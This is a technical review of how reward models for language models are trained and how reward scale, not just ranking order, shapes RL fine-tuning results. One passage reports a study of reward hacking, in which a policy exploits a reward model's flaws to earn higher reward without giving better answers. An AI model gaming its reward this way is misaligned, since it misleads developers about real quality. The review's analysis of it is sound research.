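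Better grades may explain some of the positive results. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares the losses on role-playing data, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 31,000 examples with quality labels. The margin raised pairwise accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. When the researchers added an equal amount of general data, the margin raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.3%.

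### Other curves, same data

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B with eight losses on the same collection of about 80,000 pairs. These are the resulting RewardBench scores in per cent.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| Focal with a penalty for near-ties | 93.4 | 93.9 | 96.5 |
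| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 96.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with a reshaped logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Squared, with a fixed margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy on single responses | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Bradley–Terry works best, but the top five rows are too close to support a ranking. The temperature version divides every gap by a constant, which a network can undo by multiplying its scores, so the two losses favour the same order. Yet their chat scores differed by 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues also learned that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. Removing those pairs raised the Bradley–Terry model's average from 93.8% to 94.3%, a change as large as its lead over the hinge loss.

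The last row is a more serious result, because cross-entropy on single responses is the usual loss for the kind of classifier that Sun and colleagues propose. It scored best of the eight on safety, at 94.0%, but fell far behind on chat. Liu and colleagues built their data from seven sources that differed in how preferred and rejected responses were chosen. What a response was compared with therefore depended on its source, which can make a pointwise classifier go wrong. The table doesn't test this explanation, and Liu and colleagues leave the reasons for the differences to future work.

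The hinge loss sometimes scores higher in other studies. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), replacing DPO's logistic loss with a hinge raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat responses, by 0.2 points, or by 1.35 points after correcting for response length. Wang and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.7 points for length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the 1.35-point gain could easily be noise. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) finds that hinge and paired logistic losses sometimes beat pointwise cross-entropy for a small reward model that takes another model's internal states as input.

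### Grades as softer labels

A grade can also replace the binary label itself. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) represents the annotator's answer as a number Z between 0 and 1. For instance, Z might be 1 if A is much better than B, 0.75 if it is slightly better, and 0.5 for a tie. Writing g for r(A) − r(B), the loss is

−Z · log σ(g) − (1 − Z) · log(1 − σ(g)).

The formula is linear in Z, so the expected loss depends only on the average grade. If this average equals the share of annotators who would choose A, the same rewards minimize the loss for graded and binary labels, but graded labels give less noisy estimates of them. For example, if 75% of annotators would choose A, a binary label has a variance of 0.19. If half of the annotators give a grade of 1 and half give 0.5, the average is still 0.75 but the variance is only 0.06, so a third as many labels give the same precision.

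The benefit is therefore that the model learns the same order and scale faster. In experiments with labels simulated from another reward model, finer grades improved accuracy, and so did including some ties. Developers often discard ties. Wang and colleagues removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, and *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) excludes equal and near-equal pairs because they introduce ambiguity. Setting Z to 0.5 gives a tie a clear meaning, because the loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal.

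The condition on the average grade is hard to meet, however, because grades measure how strongly people prefer an answer, while choice shares measure how predictably they choose it. In the spelling example, 99% choose the clean answer but most would call it only slightly better, so the average grade would be nearer to 0.75 than to 0.99. Training with the graded loss would then produce a smaller reward gap than training with the binary loss. The smaller gap may be more useful, but it would not match the gap between Bradley–Terry rewards.

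*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* extends its argument to the hinge loss, which is also linear in Z. With this loss, the best reward gap is m whenever the average grade is above one half, so finer grades help establish which response is better but do not affect the size of the gap.

### Predicting a rating for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* changes the output of the reward model as well as its loss. The language model reads a response and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities it assigns to those digits as its next word. Training maximises the probability that the preferred response draws a higher rating than the other:

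P = Σ_s p_preferred(s) · P(other < s).

Suppose the preferred response is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the other is equally likely to get a 6 or a 7. The preferred response is rated higher in three of the four combinations and ties in the fourth, so P is 0.75. When the model is used, the reward is the average rating.

Gaps in this reward can't exceed 8, so unanimous labels can't widen them indefinitely, though they still push the two responses towards opposite ends of the scale. On a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing this loss with Bradley–Terry lowered performance by 1.1% to 2.1% on every benchmark. On the role-playing data, however, this loss without quality labels performed about as well as Bradley–Terry with a rating margin.

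A second version also uses labels that describe each response as good, normal or bad, and concentrates the probability on scores of 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. On the mixed role-playing data, this raised the share of prompts with a good top-scoring response from 54.1% to 55.8%. With coarser, AI-produced labels for general data, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 67.3% on checkable tasks but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The quality labels improved the scale more clearly, moving most good responses to 7 or above and most bad ones to 3 or below, so a developer could set a meaningful threshold for accepting a response.

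### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Wang and colleagues' data show that comparisons contain information about the order that separate ratings lack. When two responses received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The second row of Wang and colleagues' results in the earlier table comes from training a model first to predict helpfulness ratings and then with a Bradley–Terry loss. The ratings model alone scored 93.0%. Further training with the plain Bradley–Terry loss lowered this to 92.7%, while the scaled loss raised it to 93.7%. The ratings model's scores also stay near the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, whereas the best Bradley–Terry model, an extrapolated version of the 93.7% one, gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on the same benchmark.

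Zhang and colleagues train on comparisons and ratings together, using a shared network that feeds two linear layers. One layer outputs a single reward and learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss. The other predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and learns through a squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts.

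On Gemma 2B, joint training raised the single reward's RewardBench score from 68.2% to 72.8% with 400,000 comparisons, and from 64.2% to 71.0% with 40,000. The rating layer's score improved more. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 40,000 comparisons, it rose from 66.0% to 79.9%. These improvements in ordering come partly from extra data, because the baselines were trained on only one of the two datasets.

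Zhang and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model to earn higher rewards without giving better answers. They optimised policies with PPO and used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Under the plain Bradley–Terry reward, the judge's score rose slowly and then fell while the reward itself kept rising. Under the jointly trained reward, the judge's score rose throughout. Best-of-N showed a similar contrast on Gemma 2B, with N up to 405.

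The extra data alone does not seem to explain this robustness. When Zhang and colleagues trained the two models separately and combined their scores, best-of-N performed worse on unfamiliar prompts than with Bradley–Terry alone, because the ratings model was weak. With the larger Mistral model, however, the plain reward showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts, so the problem may be less severe for stronger reward models.

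The paper's theory adds less support. Its first theorem states that the average predicted rating is at least c times the single reward, minus a constant ε, and the paper concludes that a high reward ensures respectable quality on the rated attributes. The theorem assumes that the network's features are bounded. With fixed finite weights, both outputs are therefore bounded, so some ε satisfies the inequality whatever the training method. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem doesn't show.

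### Pairs that look alike to the network

Some pairs have little influence on training even when the model gets them wrong. Xie and colleagues trace this to the network's representation of each response, the list of numbers h that the final layer turns into a reward. For the weights of that final layer, the size of the Bradley–Terry gradient is exactly

(1 − σ(z)) · ‖h_preferred − h_other‖.

The size of a pair's gradient depends on the slope of the logistic loss and the distance between the representations of the two responses. That distance is large for a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request, and small for two programs that differ by one bug. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

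One update to the final layer changes the score gap in proportion to the square of the distance, because the distance affects both the size of the update and how much the update separates the two scores. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs but one pair is a tenth as far apart as the other, its gap changes a hundredth as much.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. The closer pair's gap then changes ten times more slowly than the other pair's, rather than a hundred times. Unlike weights based on ratings, this weight doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose, so it leaves the best gap for each pair unchanged. NormBT can help only because training is short or the network can't fit every pair perfectly.

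Across two base models and two datasets, NormBT raised the RewardBench average by 1.2 to 1.7 points and reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points. The extra correct answers were concentrated among pairs with small distances, so NormBT improves the order, mainly on fine distinctions. The gain carried over to best-of-N selection from up to 402 candidates, where a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model gave higher scores to the responses NormBT selected.

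NormBT needs its running average because the typical distance drifts during training. Without the average, Gemma 2B scored 67.8%, below the 72.3% of plain Bradley–Terry. Reducing the weight of distant pairs can also improve accuracy in some categories while lowering it in others. For Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the curated data from *Skywork-Reward*, accuracy on reasoning rose from 67.1% to 74.6%, while chat fell from 86.0% to 83.8% and safety from 89.9% to 88.8%.

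## Which uses of a reward model depend on scale?

A use of a reward model depends only on order if changing the rewards without changing their order never changes the result. Best-of-N meets this condition. Most other uses don't, although each is unaffected by some changes to the rewards.

| Use | What it needs | Changes that leave the result the same |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Order within each prompt | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
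| Keeping the best answers in a whole dataset | Order across prompts | One increasing transformation for all prompts |
| KL-regularised reinforcement learning, β fixed | Differences within each prompt | Adding a constant for each prompt |
| Comparing policies by average reward | Ratios between differences, including across prompts | Adding a constant for each prompt, or multiplying all rewards by one positive number |
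| Best-of-N with the sum of two rewards | An exchange rate between the two rewards | Adding a constant for each prompt, or multiplying both rewards by the same positive number |
| Predicting how annotators will split | Differences in units of annotator error | Adding a constant for each prompt |

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the best policy under a KL penalty is

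π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π,

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards.

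Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability. These two sets of rewards have the same order but different best policies.

| Rewards | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | over 0.999 on the first response |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.49, 0.44, 0.07 | 0.73, 0.27, almost 0 |

If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the best policy raises the objective by 0.31 over the reference model. A policy trained on rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, which put the responses in the same order, raises it by only 0.22. Scale matters less as β shrinks, because both policies then approach the single best response.

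Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, give a general formula for weak steering, when β is large compared with the rewards. The divergence between the ideal policy and the one that an imperfect reward produces is then approximately

Var(r̂ − r) / (2β²),

where the variance is over responses from the reference model. The formula contains the size of the errors and makes no reference to order. Suppose the true rewards are 2, 1.9 and 0. A model that learns 1.9, 2 and 0 gets the order wrong, but its error variance is only 0.007. A model that learns 2, 1 and 0 gets the order right and has an error variance of 0.18, so it does about 27 times as much damage.

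The overall scale of the rewards doesn't have to be right, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, which developers tune anyway. For this reason, it was harmless for Christiano and colleagues to normalise rewards to a fixed standard deviation. But tuning β can't correct rewards whose proportions are wrong.

Ordering responses correctly still guarantees an improvement over the reference model. If the learned reward is any increasing function of the true one, e^(r̂/β) is larger for better responses, so the optimal policy moves probability from worse responses to better ones. Whatever minimum quality a developer sets, the new policy meets it at least as often as the reference model did. In the example, both policies raise the probability of the best response above one third and the probability of the best two above two thirds. But the order doesn't determine which policy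 is preferable, because the first gives the best response more often and the second avoids the worst more often.

### Policies that randomise

A language model samples its responses, so choosing between policies means choosing between probability distributions over responses. For example, one policy might always give the middle of three responses, while another gives the best or the worst with equal probability. If the rewards for the best, middle and worst responses are 2, 1.5 and 0, the first policy averages 1.5 and the second averages 1. If the middle reward is 0.5 instead, the first policy averages 0.5 and the second still averages 1. Changing the middle reward therefore reverses the ranking of the policies, even though the ranking of the responses stays the same.

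John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how choices between lotteries can supply the missing scale. If a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, the person acts as if maximising the average of some utility. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change which of the two the person prefers. These preferences determine the utilities except for their zero point and unit.

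An annotator could say what chance of getting the best response, and otherwise the worst, would be as good as getting the middle response for certain. An answer of 75% puts the middle response at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, and an answer of 25% puts it at 0.5. The annotator still only makes choices, without stating a number of units.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function preserve each of several results computed from it. A source of data is sufficient for a use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result. The theorems cover agents that take many steps, but they become simpler for one prompt and one response. If the agent only needs an optimal policy, a change is harmless if the same responses stay best. If it follows a policy with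 an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, the only harmless change is adding a constant for each prompt.

They also find that Bradley–Terry comparisons contain more information than error-free ones, because choices of the lower-reward option reveal the size of reward differences. But they warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

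Order can be insufficient even for an agent without a KL penalty if its actions have uncertain outcomes. For example, a coding agent may have to choose between a patch that is certain to produce an acceptable program and a rewrite that might produce an excellent one or a broken one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that purely ordinal information can't identify the optimal policy in environments like this. Best-of-N avoids the problem when the reward model scores finished answers, because their quality no longer depends on chance.

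### Trade-offs across prompts

Training often improves a language model's answers to some prompts at the expense of others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 validation pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs had a higher loss than at the start. This shows that training moved some preferences the wrong way, though it doesn't prove that the model's answers got worse.

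To choose between such changes, a developer needs to know how much each one matters. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and another makes improvements worth 0.2 units each on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first adds far more total value, 100 units compared with 0.4.

They turn this into an impossibility theorem: no algorithm whose only data are which of two responses to the same prompt is better can always select the most preferred model. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model better on a different prompt. Two developers agree about the better response to each prompt but want different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must give them both the same model, which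 is the wrong choice for one of them.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that if preferences over models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a model's value is the sum of its average rewards on each prompt. The preferences determine these rewards up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate additive constant for each prompt. The preferences belong to a single developer, so the result doesn't rely on disagreement between people.

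The theorem has three limits:

- It covers the worst case. If one available model gives the best answer to every prompt, there is no trade-off and the order is enough.
- Its comparisons contain no noise. With Bradley–Terry annotators and repeated labels, the minority choices would provide a scale, although it might not be the developer's.
- It covers only choices between responses to the same prompt. Asking the developer which of two whole models is better, or which of two improvements matters more, also produces an ordinal answer, and enough such answers would determine the trade-off.

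A KL penalty also forces trade-offs between prompts, because under a limit on total divergence, more divergence on one prompt leaves less for the others. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, equally likely under the reference model, with a reward gap of 2 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second. At β = 1, the best policy gives the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 55% on the second, which raises total reward by 0.77. If a reward model has the right order but makes the two gaps equal, a policy with the same total divergence gives the better response 78% of the time on both prompts, and total reward rises by 0.62, about four fifths of the gain with the correct gaps.

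### Asking annotators for a price

Whitfill and Slocum measured importance directly by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators supplied more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data. Naming a price took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. The payments were hypothetical, and some annotators instead rated each improvement relative to a standard one. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's answers by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. Agreement was about 67% on a small set that several people labelled.

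The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors that annotators make on a given pair, not for how reward gaps vary from pair to pair. So the model can hold even though the prices had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum take as evidence against it.

For training, they replaced DPO's logistic loss with a squared error:

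(g_preferred − g_other − w)²,

where g is the implicit reward and w is the price. They call this method cardinal DPO, or CDPO. In the first experiment, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so people could also say which whole model they preferred. CDPO selected a model at least as good as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods chose differently in only 48 cases. CDPO alone was right in 32 of them and DPO alone in 4, while the annotator was indifferent in the other 12.

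This is the most direct evidence that importance helps predict preferences over models. Order and importance also led to the same choice in 88% of cases. The result may be somewhat inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

The second experiment treated a reward model's scores as the true rewards. CDPO received the exact reward gaps, DPO received only their signs, and CDPO's policy earned 50% more reward over the starting model. A Bradley–Terry fit infers scale from how often labels conflict, and DPO's labels never did. The experiment therefore compares full scale with order alone and doesn't test how well Bradley–Terry estimates scale from noisy choices.

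The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real prices. The first five rows give the share of held-out pairs on which the model favoured the annotator's choice.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
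| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO does better on important pairs and worse on style, with almost no change overall, which fits the theory. But the evidence is fragile because the scores depend heavily on the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, CDPO's unweighted score rose to 65.0%, while with a stronger one both methods scored 34.0%, which is worse than guessing. These changes are much larger than the differences in the table, for which Whitfill and Slocum report no standard errors.

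Prices also can't reveal a difference that annotators overlook. They solve the problem of the spelling mistake, but annotators who miss a dangerous dose in a medical answer will offer nothing to remove it.

### Adding rewards together

Developers often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then add their outputs. This makes even best-of-N depend on scale. Suppose response A has a helpfulness reward of 2 and a harmlessness reward of 0, and response B has 1 and 1.5. B wins by 2.5 to 2. If the helpfulness rewards become 3 and 1, which preserves their order, A wins by 3 to 2.5.

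Bradley–Terry rewards from separate fits have no common unit, because each fit measures reward gaps relative to the size of its own annotators' errors. If the harmlessness annotators are twice as consistent as the helpfulness annotators, harmlessness gets twice the weight in a combined reward unless the developer adjusts for it.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve the problem of units by converting each reward into a probability. They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt, and use

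u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_reference)

as the new reward. With this reward and a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy samples from the reference model's responses in proportion to the probability that each is good. Adding two transformed rewards multiplies two probabilities, so the sum rewards responses that are both helpful and harmless. This interpretation requires the two judgements to be independent once the prompt and response are fixed.

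For example, suppose one response beats the reference response with probability 0.9 on both qualities, and another beats it with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw Bradley–Terry rewards have the same sum, because the second response's large lead on one quality makes up for its deficit on the other. The transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested both sums on Anthropic's data, with small T5 reward models and a PaLM 2 policy. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, in PPO and in best-of-N with N up to 191. Both this measure and the transformation favour balanced responses, so the result shows that the method achieves its own aim. A developer willing to trade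 some harmlessness for more helpfulness would need a different measure.

Another option is to learn the exchange rate from a small number of direct judgements. Sargood and colleagues combined four automatic measures of how well an image matches a prompt, learning the weights from either 32 scores from a stronger reward model or 128 rankings derived from it. On the seven image tasks in their main comparison, the average reward of the generated images was 7.51 away from the target before steering. Equal weights reduced this gap to 2.73, weights learned from rankings to 1.71, and weights learned from scores to 1.27. Rankings did well here partly because the researchers generated them with the kind of noise their ranking model assumed.

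### Methods that discard or reshape scale

A defender of order consistency can reply that many successful training methods already discard part of the scale. The next table applies three such methods to three sets of rewards. The log-sigmoid uses the middle response as its reference, and the reference model gives the three responses equal probability.

| Rewards | Group normalisation | Log-sigmoid | Quantile |
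|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | −0.31, −0.69, −1.31 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.76, 0.65, −1.41 | −0.64, −0.69, −2.04 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | −0.64, −0.69, −0.74 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 |

Group normalisation is part of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within a group, so rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 2, 1.9, 0 still produce different training signals. But it removes differences in scale between prompts, so a prompt whose rewards barely differ has as much influence as one whose rewards differ greatly. If the small differences are mostly errors in the reward model, normalisation amplifies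 those errors.

With groups of two, only the order survives, because the better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse the policy at which training would settle, leaving aside the algorithm's limit on the size of each update. If a(y) is the average normalised reward of a response in groups drawn from that policy, their analysis leads to

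π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β).

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and β is 0.04, GRPO with groups of two settles at a 98% probability for the better response, whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 10. Vojnovic and Yun give this β as the default in a common software library. The standard KL-regularised objective would give the better response a probability of 56% for the smaller gap and almost 100% for the larger one. GRPO's formula also differs from the standard exponential one because its penalty acts like a KL divergence with the two policies reversed. Removing the division by the standard deviation and using the ordinary KL penalty would restore the standard solution.

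The log-sigmoid transformation mostly preserves reward differences below the reference response and shrinks those above it. Moving from 3 units below the reference to 2 below adds 0.92 to the transformed reward, while moving from 2 above to 3 above adds 0.08. Suppose two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At a penalty strength of 1, raw Bradley–Terry rewards multiply the odds in favour of the second by 10, while the transformed rewards multiply them by only 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice this difference, and that a reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

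In their experiments with a single reward, the transformation gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every level of divergence from the starting model. The resulting policies also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. The method still depends on the Bradley–Terry scale, because σ(r − r_reference) is a true probability only if the reward gaps are correct. It also requires a reference for each prompt. Using zero as the reference for every prompt performed worse than the raw reward, because the constant in a Bradley–Terry reward can vary from prompt to prompt.

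Quantile rewards discard the most information about scale. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces a response's reward with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Any increasing transformation of the reward leaves this share unchanged, so the method, QRPO, performs KL-regularised reinforcement learning using only the order of rewards within each prompt.

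Discarding the scale also makes the normalising constant Z easy to compute. With raw rewards, Z is hard to estimate because rare responses with very high rewards dominate it. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate could take about 10^40 samples. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so Z is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1). Training can then fit the best policy to the reward of one response at a time, without pairs.

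The drawback is that QRPO treats all prompts alike. At β = 0.1, its ideal policy diverges from the reference model by 1.30 on every prompt, about as much as best-of-9 sampling, no matter how much the responses differ in quality. A response that beats every sample from the reference model gets a quantile of 1, so the reward doesn't measure how much better it is than those samples.

This loss of scale didn't prevent good results. On programming problems from LeetCode, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of test cases on average before training, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. REBEL, which fits the policy to raw reward differences with a squared error, reached 26.1%. CDPO uses the same squared error with human prices in place of a reward model's differences, and Whitfill and Slocum found that it beat DPO. So keeping the scale doesn't reliably help, and the quality of the scale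 may matter as much as its presence. The methods also differ in other ways, including how they use pairs, so neither comparison isolates the effect of scale.

### Is the Bradley–Terry scale the right one?

Only two of these uses, predicting annotators' choices and calculating the probability that a response beats a reference, need the Bradley–Terry scale itself. The others need a measure of how much better one response is than another, and Bradley–Terry gaps provide it only if annotators choose more consistently when the difference matters more. Sun and colleagues are therefore right that a developer can do without this scale. But outside best-of-N and similar uses, a developer who has the correct order must still decide how much each difference should count. Dividing by the standard deviation or using quantiles is one way of deciding this, because it gives every prompt similar weight.

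The Bradley–Terry scale works well when annotators agree most about the differences that matter most. If they split 99/1 over a clear medical error and 55/45 over two harmless phrasings, a KL-regularised policy changes mainly its medical answers. If both differences had equal weight, the policy would diverge from the reference model as much on phrasing as on medical answers.

The Bradley–Terry scale works badly when annotators overlook what matters. In the examples above, they prefer the response without the spelling mistake 99 to 1, but the safe dose over the dangerous one only 55 to 45. If the reference model gives the two responses to each prompt equal probability, a policy trained on Bradley–Terry rewards at β = 1 reproduces these splits exactly, so it gives the dangerous dose 45% of the time. At β = 0.1 it still does so 12% of the time, although it almost never makes the spelling mistake.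 Quantile rewards at β = 0.1 reduce the dangerous dose to 0.7%, and best-of-N never returns it if the safe answer is among the candidates. All of these methods start from the same correct order, but the Bradley–Terry scale makes the result worse because it gives similar rewards to responses that annotators are unsure how to rank, even when one is much better.

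## Does a more accurate order produce a better trained model?

A reward model with higher ranking accuracy usually gives better results with best-of-N, but accuracy is a much weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning. One reason is that the gaps between rewards, not just their order, affect how fast the policy improves and which policy is best under a KL penalty. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that orders every pair correctly.

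### Small gaps and slow learning

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make responses with above-average reward more likely. Suppose a policy has only two possible responses and gives A the probability p = σ(θ), where θ is the only number that training can change. Without a KL penalty, the expected reward changes with θ at the rate

p(1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B)).

The variance of the reward over the policy's responses is p(1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B))². The variance and the gradient are both small when the two rewards are close, or when the policy almost always gives the same response. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, raising p from 50% to 90% takes about 13 units of time with a reward gap of 1 and about 1,330 with a gap of 0.01, although the order is correct in both cases.

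Normalising the rewards to a common range would fix reward gaps that are too small everywhere, but not gaps that are too small only among the responses the policy usually gives. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the policy gives A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. One reward model scores them 1, 0.98 and −1, which is the correct order. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0, which puts B and C in the wrong order. If training can adjust each response's probability separately, the true reward initially rises about 58 times as fast under the second model, because it scores the two common responses much further apart.

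Razin and colleagues prove that, for any language model that generates text token by token, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Their proof that an inaccurate reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one assumes a simpler policy, with a separate parameter for each response. Both results assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

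Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models suits every policy.

### Testing variance against accuracy

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others sampled for the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, a step that would offset low variance. They used scores from a reference reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward.

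They trained five reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. They then normalised all the rewards to the same scale.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
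|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The compressed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, one learned reward worked better than the true reward.

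The correlations cover only six reward models. One of them, the compressed reward, is perfectly accurate but designed to train the policy slowly, which helps make the correlation for accuracy negative. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together, so those runs can't separate their effects. The compressed reward is better evidence because it differs from the true reward only in the size of the gaps between rewards.

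High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and there was no matching increase in the true reward.

### Wrong orders that speed up training

Some mistakes in the order can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses. In their simplest setting, the score that determines a response's probability grows at the rate

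(probability of the response) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 30%, and the rest have rewards of −1. The mediocre response's score initially grows 26 times as fast as the best one's, because the policy produces it much more often. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 too, its score falls slightly and the best response's score grows fastest.

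Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. The theorem assumes that the responses share no features. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, moving the model towards it doesn't necessarily slow training.

They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. The all-or-nothing reward carries less information about order, since it scores an answer that satisfies one constraint the same as an answer that satisfies neither. Yet when one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that constraint under the half-point reward and both under the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed,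 so neither design is always better.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result?

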